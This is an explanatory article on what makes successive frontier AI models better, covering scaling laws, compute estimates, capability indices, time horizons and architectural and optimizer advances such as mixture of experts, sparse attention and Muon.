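# What makes each new frontier AI model better than the last: pretraining scale, reinforcement learning, data, architecture and how they combine

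## How frontier models are built and how their gains are measured

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are at or near the highest of its time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict how a text continues, then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, release new models every few months, and each usually scores higher than the one before. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement because developers usually change more than one thing between models.

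The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests, is a single score for a model's general capability. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o (2024) scores about 129, o1 (December 2024) about 142 and o3 (April 2025) about 147. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers, which changed both the training and the amount of computation behind each answer. The underlying network and its training text may also have changed, but OpenAI published neither the size nor the data of any of the three models when it released them. The scores alone can't show which change produced the 13-point gain from GPT-4o to o1. Explaining that gain starts with understanding what each stage of training does and what the scores measure.

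### The stages of training

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are set at random. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through it, mostly web pages, books and code, split into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text fluently and holds a great deal of knowledge. It makes a poor assistant, though, because it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it.

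Towards the end of pretraining, developers commonly switch to a smaller, more selective data mixture with more mathematics, good code and long documents. Some call this phase mid-training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, and the result is still a base model, but it is stronger in the areas the developer selected. An outsider who sees only the finished base model cannot distinguish this phase from the rest of pretraining.

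Everything after that is post-training. Fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with good responses, written by people or other models, and uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. The resulting model follows instructions and answers in the expected form. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model in RL environments, which are sets of tasks with tools and an automatic scorer. It needs no example responses, but it takes a lot of computation. For a programming task, the environment might contain a code base with a bug and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The model makes many attempts, the tests score them, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. (In an older variant, still in use, the scorer is a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer.) RL produces a model that reasons at length,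 checks its work and uses tools.

Deployment does not change a model's parameters. The developer places the model in a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Each answer then uses inference-time compute, which is computation spent on reasoning or on several attempts at the same problem. Most published test scores reflect the combination of model, harness and inference-time compute. For example, Epoch AI's table lists o1 and o3 at their "high" reasoning setting, and the same parameters would probably have scored lower at a lower setting.

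Pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge and the harness lets it apply it, according to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), writing that the many other techniques in use mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Both are practitioners' rules of thumb, and how far RL adds abilities that the base model lacked is disputed. The stages also affect each other. A finished model can write training text for its successor, so a gain from last year's RL may show up in this year's pretraining.

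### Counting the computation

The size of a pretraining run depends mainly on two numbers, the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D. A common rule gives the training compute C, in arithmetic operations (FLOP):

C = 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. For a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, N should include only the parameters that a token uses.

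Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes C = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10,000 chips finish in about 17 days. The same amount of compute could instead train a model with 200 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, and the formula can't be used to predict which of the two models will be better.

A deployed model skips the four learning operations, so it uses about 2 × N FLOP per token. A 10,000-token answer from the model above takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a three-billionth of the compute used in the pretraining run. RL requires both kinds of computation, because the model generates attempts and the algorithm then learns from them. The compute used in an RL run is hard to estimate from outside because it depends on the number and length of the attempts, and developers seldom publish either.

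### Loss and perplexity

The direct measure of a base model is its loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose a text has three tokens to predict, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

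Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent, and the same example shows why. An ideal code uses one bit for a token with probability 0.5, two bits for one with probability 0.25 and about a third of a bit for one with probability 0.8. Better predictions therefore produce a smaller file, and the loss is in effect the size of the compressed text.

Loss on held-out text is a smooth measure that takes little compute, but the test text has to stay out of training, since a model can memorise what it has seen. If two models split text into tokens differently, their per-token losses can't be compared until they are converted to a common unit such as loss per byte. The result also depends on which text is used. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test that scores models on 546 separate domains of English and code, because a good fit to one kind of text may not extend to others.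 Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 come from a single fixed set drawn from its own code base.

The main limitation of loss is that it measures only the base model, not anything done afterward. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that ECI scores for open-weight reasoning models rise over time even when the base model's loss stays the same, so loss doesn't capture whatever raised those scores.

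### Effective compute

A developer can improve a model by using more training compute or by training it better, and researchers would like to measure both in the same unit. Epoch AI explains the usual method in its Gradient Updates newsletter. When capability is plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale, models built with the same recipe but different amounts of compute lie along a rising line. If the developer improves the recipe, perhaps by filtering its data more carefully, the line shifts to the left because each level of capability now takes less compute. The size of the shift is the compute-efficiency gain. If a level of capability used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and now takes 10²⁴, the gain is 3.

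Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains. If a developer triples its training compute and adopts a recipe with a gain of 3, its effective compute grows ninefold. By this measure, its model should match one trained with the old recipe on nine times the compute. Epoch AI includes better data as well as better algorithms in these gains, so a large gain does not prove that anyone invented a better algorithm.

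The picture assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. Sometimes they diverge, and the gain then depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured. The newsletter's example comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. To reach the same loss, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Those runs are tiny by frontier standards, and nobody knows whether the lines keep diverging at the same rate at much larger scales.

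If they do diverge, though, the credit is hard to divide. A laboratory that adopted the Transformer but never enlarged its runs would have had only the gain of 6.3. The rest came only with scale, so it resulted from the design and the budget together.

What the graph shows also depends on its vertical axis. If the axis is loss, the graph shows improvements from pretraining but none from post-training. Plotting test scores instead includes gains from every stage, but defects in the tests also affect the results.

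### Scoring the finished model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the leading models score near 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them, and scores on its harder replacement start again near zero on a different scale. ECI puts results from different benchmarks on a common scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks. The method relies on models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. If several models each score 80% on test A and 30% on test B, then B is harder, and the difference in difficulty can be estimated. A new model tested only on B can then be placed on the same scale as an old one tested only on A.

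Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, a standard one from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI, not its training compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores climb around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, so the same advance looks much larger on ARC-AGI.

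Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any relation that researchers later find between ECI and compute was not built into the index. The estimates are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 143.9 to 148.9 for o3 and 120.6 to 133.0 for the last version of GPT-4o. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which inflates the result, and that a highly specialised model may score low overall while being very good in its own field. Anthropic keeps an internal variant, AECI. It is based mostly on unpublished benchmarks, and its values are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to online notes about it titled *Epoch AI*.

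The other widely used scale comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve:

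log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The horizon is the time at which the log-odds are zero. With made-up values of a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, and time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same model would succeed on about 78% of half-hour tasks and 37% of four-hour ones.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish tasks at their horizon much faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so the horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

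Individual time-horizon estimates are imprecise. In a note on the measure's limits published by METR (2026), one of its main authors puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The human completion times used in the estimates are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed in any version of the analysis, so the measure is better for showing a trend than for ranking two models with similar scores. Horizons also depend on the field, and those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR called results above 16 hours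 unreliable on its old task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new and harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours.

The METR note also points out that any task a computer can score can serve as an RL environment, and that developers train heavily on such tasks. Tests built from these tasks may therefore overstate what models can do in messier work, and may exaggerate RL's contribution in particular.

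### Scales without natural units

Neither scale has natural units. Epoch AI set the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. The spacing between models is also partly a convention. Under the logistic formula, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. This depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a different S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well but space the models differently.

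Time horizons are measured in human working time, but an hour of human work does not correspond to a fixed amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

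The same progress also looks different on the two scales. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so progress that forms a straight line on the index forms an exponential curve on the time horizon. The choice of scale therefore affects how much credit each improvement gets. Suppose a developer makes two changes to a model, and change A raises its horizon from one hour to two, then change B raises it from two hours to four. Change B contributed twice as much as change A in hours, but the same amount in doublings. If the developer had made change B first, and each change had still doubled the horizon, change A would have contributed more hours.

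## Larger pretraining runs

The most direct way to improve a base model is to enlarge its pretraining run, with more parameters, more tokens or both. A network with few parameters can store only the most common patterns in text, such as grammar and well-known facts. A bigger one also has room for rare patterns, like the order of arguments in an obscure software function. More tokens help because a rare pattern must appear several times before training can distinguish it from a coincidence. Each further pattern is rarer than the last and improves fewer predictions, so the returns diminish. This is the usual intuition, but researchers found the relationship between scale and performance by experiment, and nobody has derived its exact numbers from theory.

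### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. They trained many small Transformers and found that loss falls as a power law. In their fit, each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. This helps with planning because, as the textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* describes, a team can fit a curve to small models and risk a year of cluster time on the extrapolation.

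The 2020 fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) contradicted this advice. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the parameter updates as training goes on and which the 2020 experiments had not matched to the length of each run. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's Gopher,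 which used roughly the same compute but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the tokens.

They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite network and the third is the penalty for finite text. The constants of 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla's N = 7 × 10¹⁰ and D = 1.4 × 10¹², they give

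L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times the compute, split evenly, makes both N and D about 3.16 times larger. The two penalties shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, the loss falls to about 1.86, and perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.5. Using all the extra compute for a larger network would have lowered the loss only to about 1.89. Even with unlimited parameters, a model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85, barely below the 1.86 from the even split.

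Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later reconstructed the data from the 2022 paper's charts, refitted the formula, and showed that these constants were wrong because the original fitting routine had stopped too early. The old constants favour several times more tokens per parameter than the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The corrected ones (E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366) put the optimum for Chinchilla's budget at about 18, close to that recommendation.

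| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With the corrected constants, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.05 and the second by a little over 0.03. All these values are specific to the text and architecture DeepMind used at the time. Both have since changed, but the shape of the curve carries over.

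### Training past the compute-optimal point

The 2022 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training. A commercial model may generate trillions of tokens over its lifetime, each requiring about 2 × N FLOP.

Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's loss from a model half the size. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters reaches it after about 3.6 trillion training tokens, instead of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Training takes 30% more compute, but each token the model processes after training takes half as much. The compute saved exceeds the extra training compute once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use.

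Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for a smaller model, because the model has to write out a very large number of attempts. A model half the size can write twice as many with the same compute. It also tends to finish each attempt sooner, which matters when training has to wait for long attempts to end.

Meta went very far in this direction in 2024 with the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged from response speed that xAI's Grok 3, which came from one of the largest runs, was much smaller than the compute-optimal size for its training budget. It suggested that xAI had chosen the size with RL and everyday use in mind, giving up some of the benefit of a bigger pretraining run.

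The optimum is higher than twenty tokens per parameter for a mixture of experts, where the ratio is usually counted per active parameter, meaning the parameters that a single token uses. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, used ratios of 60 and 120 for a design with one parameter in eight active. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence that a developer has trained past the optimum.

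### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and said it had used more pretraining compute and data than for any of its earlier models. It did not train the model to reason at length before answering, so GPT-4.5 is an unusually clear test of pretraining scale. The test was not controlled, because OpenAI also reported changes to the architecture and optimisation and never published the model's size. Redwood Research thought GPT-4.5 was perhaps the only model at the time that clearly had ten times the effective compute of GPT-4.

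In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4.5 scored 71% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 54% for GPT-4o, and 37% against 9% on the AIME, a mathematics competition. But o3-mini, a small model OpenAI had trained to reason with RL, scored 80% and 87% on the same tests. GPT-4.5 was also slow, and it cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token. Many users liked its writing and breadth of knowledge, but the general reception was lukewarm. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer service.

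The scaling formula predicts that a tenfold larger pretraining run will lower the loss by no more than a few hundredths, which is a reason for caution about some observers' conclusion that pretraining had stopped improving models. How much such a reduction improves test scores is a separate question. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's internal index, ten points above GPT-4o but twelve below o3, which had a higher pretraining loss.

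Redwood Research left the question open in May 2025. It judged GPT-4.5 substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and thought OpenAI probably hadn't applied RL to it very effectively because RL is inconvenient on a model that large. The disappointing returns might also have come from a shortage of good text. As developers got better at selecting the best data, the remaining tokens were worth less. Grok 3, the other very large run of the period, was hard to interpret because the model was small for its training compute, xAI's methods were probably behind OpenAI's, and public reports may have overstated the compute.

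Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5, released that August, had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It thought OpenAI could get more capability in the time available by concentrating on post-training a smaller model, and it expected the decline in compute to be temporary. GPT-5 scored above o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a developer could advance the frontier for at least one generation while using less total training compute.

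### Bigger base models in 2026

Larger pretrained bases came back in 2026. Anthropic added the Mythos and Fable models as a tier above Opus, previously its largest line. It has not published parameter counts, but it has ranked four recent models by the size and strength of their pretrained bases. According to 机器之心, the ranking from lowest to highest is Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

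The available figures are outside guesses, and most of them start from hardware. A model runs efficiently when all its parameters fit in the memory of one tightly connected group of chips. Nvidia's recent racks hold 14 or 20 terabytes. At one byte per parameter, a model with 6 to 7 trillion parameters fills up to half of the smaller rack and leaves the rest for the text being processed. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* used this reasoning to guess 6 to 7 trillion total parameters for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The commenter also guessed about 10 trillion for Claude Mythos. Google's chip groups have far more memory than a model of that size needs, so the Mythos guess mainly assumes a plausible step up from Opus.

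These guesses could easily be off by a factor of two. If OpenAI stores parameters in half a byte each, the same rack would hold 12 to 15 trillion, although the commenter thought such a large jump unlikely. The number of active parameters is even less certain. A 10-trillion-parameter model would use about 1.2 trillion parameters for each token if one in eight were active, as people commonly assume of GPT-4, but about 330 billion if one in thirty were, as in the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, so it would be uncertain by a factor of several even if the estimate of total size were correct.

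Hardware may also explain the timing. One participant in the discussion *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* argues that the first Opus 4 models were slow, expensive and short of RL because the Amazon chip systems they needed were not available in quantity until Opus 4.5. If that is right, Opus 4.5 could have run faster without being smaller, although another participant took its speed as a sign that Anthropic had shrunk it. Hardware would also help explain GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before it had machines well suited to RL on a model of that size.

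### The 10²⁶ disclosure

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and most of the leading models of 2023 and 2024 took between that and 10²⁶. Epoch AI measured growth in frontier training compute at 4.5 times a year. Redwood Research expected about 3.5 times, with spending growing 2.6 times a year and chips delivering 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Three years of growth from GPT-4 at these rates would put the largest runs of 2026 between 9 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

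On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper and are now both at Anthropic, gave a figure well below that. Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and McCandlish, in a post on X, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases considerably less. McCandlish added that some of these models had pushed the frontier of capabilities.

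The statement covers most, but not all, of the models Anthropic released in 2026, and excludes the stronger ones it has kept internal. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL as well as pretraining. It is unclear from the reported statement whether the figure also includes compute used to write synthetic data, or compute used for a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learned from. Nesov points out that the Mythos and Fable models could all be above 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thinks the models below it are Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, although Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

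Nesov's own earlier estimate shows how an outsider could go wrong. He had put the original Opus 4 pretraining run at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He worked back from what Anthropic charges for each token, assumed a profit margin and a level of chip efficiency, and arrived at about 650 billion active parameters. At 120 tokens per parameter, the C = 6 × N × D rule gives

6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

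After the disclosure, he revised his assumptions to 450 billion active parameters, 60 training tokens per active parameter and less efficient use of the chips, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both sets of assumptions are compatible with the same public prices, so those prices don't narrow the estimate much. His first estimate also assumed 8-bit arithmetic. A chip performs at least twice as many operations per second in that format as in the usual 16-bit one, so training runs with equal FLOP counts can take different amounts of chip time.

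Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use to define a frontier model. Redwood Research similarly guessed in 2025 that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and then-current methods wouldn't be much worse than o3. By contrast, an MIT analysis of models released up to 2025 attributed most of the differences at the frontier to training compute.

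Nesov gives an example of how both can be partly right. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic's newer pretraining recipes are about 3 times as compute-efficient. A model of the same quality would then take about 10²⁶ FLOP, but a larger run would still produce a better one.

### Why total compute grows anyway

Anthropic has plenty of chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending.

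Serving customers accounts for less than half of the rest. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers, and most went on research and development. Kaplan names experiments, synthetic data and RL as the large uses. A laboratory may test hundreds of changes on small and medium-sized models before a few of them enter the final recipe, and the finished model's FLOP count doesn't include those tests.

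This kind of spending also rises as research speeds up. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If AI tools quadruple effective labour while compute stays fixed, progress only slightly more than doubles, because there isn't enough compute to test the additional ideas promptly. To quadruple progress, the laboratory has to quadruple its experimental compute too.

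Redwood Research expected training runs to get shorter when algorithms were advancing quickly, because a developer fixes most of the recipe at the start and a six-month run misses up to six months of improvements. Developers can also continue pretraining an existing base model instead of starting again, which may spread the cost of one large run across several releases. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic do this, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5.

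None of this sets a maximum run size. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fifteen times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of the year's Claude models stayed under.

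## Better architectures, optimizers and training recipes

Kaplan credits the strong Claude models of 2026 mainly to better algorithms. These include new architectures, which change how a model computes a prediction from text, and new optimizers, which change how its parameters are updated after each batch of training text. A training recipe includes both, along with settings such as the learning rate. Researchers test a change with an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. They usually report the result as a compute-efficiency gain, meaning how much less compute training needs to reach the same loss.

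Most published ablations come from universities and developers of open-weight models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their designs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, combines most of the changes described here.

### Mixture of experts

In each layer of a standard, "dense" Transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces each one with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for every token and runs only the top few. The model can then store more patterns without doing more arithmetic per token.

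In its launch post, Kimi (2026) gives K3 a total of 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts per layer, of which 16 run for each token. The model card from Kimi puts the active parameters at 104 billion and lists enough dimensions to check both figures. Each expert takes in 3,584 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072. If it has the three weight matrices usual for its type, it contains

3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters

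Of the model's 93 layers, 92 have experts, so the experts hold 33 million × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The 16 experts that run per token in each of these layers hold 49 billion parameters in total. The rest of the 104 billion parameters used per token are in parts that every token uses, such as attention and two shared experts per layer. K3 therefore needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 27 times as much.

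That dense model would probably predict better, so the fair comparison is with a dense model trained on the same compute. Estimates of the gain vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a factor of about 2, taken from earlier studies. A commenter on an online discussion of that paper, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, used another set of experiments to derive a factor of 3 with one parameter in eight active and 6 with one in 32. The models needed three and six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model to reach those gains, so studies that give both designs the same number of tokens would underestimate the benefit.

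The gain may also grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another of 20 at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the advantage over a dense model increased with compute.

Moonshot found a similar benefit from adding experts when it designed Kimi K2, K3's predecessor. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a larger pool of experts consistently lowered validation loss at fixed training compute. K2 had 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model whose design it followed. A larger pool also needs more memory, because the chips must hold every expert even though each token uses only a few. The router can also send too many tokens to a few experts and leave the rest nearly untrained. K3 corrects this imbalance by calculating each expert's adjustment directly from the distribution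 of router scores.

### Compressed and sparse attention

In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model must also keep a record of every earlier token in memory. Both burdens become severe for coding agents, whose working text can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Developers have attacked the problem in three ways. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the record of each token into a short vector. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) keeps a single summary of fixed size, which it updates and partly fades with each new token, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Because a fixed summary inevitably loses detail, K3 uses KDA in 69 layers and keeps 24 layers of MLA, which can still look up any earlier token. Huanqiu reports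 that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said an earlier model with this mixture wrote five to six times as fast on texts of 128,000 to a million tokens.

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaced the 24 MLA layers with a sparse design from DeepSeek. A small learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token, and the main attention calculation uses only those. At K3's full context length of 1,048,576 tokens, it uses at most one position in 512.

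An ablation that compares loss on short texts would show little or no gain from any of this. The benefit comes when serving the model and when running reinforcement learning with long attempts.

### Connections between layers, and looped layers

In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum that later layers take as input. After dozens of layers, an early layer's output is a small part of the total. With Attention Residuals, another Moonshot design, each layer sets its own weights on earlier outputs. K3 groups its layers into blocks and weights whole blocks to limit the overhead, which Raschka reports is about 4% for training and 2% for running the model.

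*Meta-Attention* (2026) reports that Attention Residuals originally showed a 1.25-fold compute advantage and was checked on a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes a competing design, provides a useful second measurement. Across four model sizes, it found average gains of 1.35 for Attention Residuals, 1.30 for a related method used by DeepSeek and 1.58 for the new design. The inventors' tuning may have raised the result for their own design, but they had no such incentive to inflate the result for Attention Residuals.

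A looped transformer adds depth by running the same layers several times for each token. A block of 24 layers applied four times does as much computation as a 96-layer model but stores the parameters of only 24 layers. The repeated passes may help with problems that need several steps of reasoning, but they add no parameters for storing facts. A looped model could therefore store fewer facts than an ordinary model that uses the same compute.

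According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. If so, the usual formula for estimating compute from outside, C = 6 × N × D, would underestimate that model's compute, because it assumes that each active parameter is used once per token. With four passes, the looped layers would use four times as much compute as the formula gives, even if the estimated number of parameters were correct.

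### The Muon optimizer

After each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. AdamW, long the standard optimizer, sets a separate step size for each parameter based on its recent gradients. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. The raw update usually pushes a matrix strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, and Muon makes these pushes about equal, even if one was 100 times as strong as another. This probably helps the model learn patterns that are too rare to dominate the raw update.

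According to Huanqiu, Yang said that Moonshot's version of Muon, MuonClip, is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. Muon needed extra work to be usable at K2's size of about a trillion parameters, because the scores that attention uses to compare tokens grew out of control and training diverged. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the fix, QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights responsible when the scores become too large. K3 applies Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

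### What the combined design achieved

In its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot estimates K3's overall gain over K2 at a factor of about 2.5. This includes the effect of better training data and applies to the stage before reinforcement learning. It excludes the gain from switching from AdamW to Muon, because K2 already used Muon. If Attention Residuals contributed a factor of 1.25 and the gains multiply, everything else contributed a factor of about 2.

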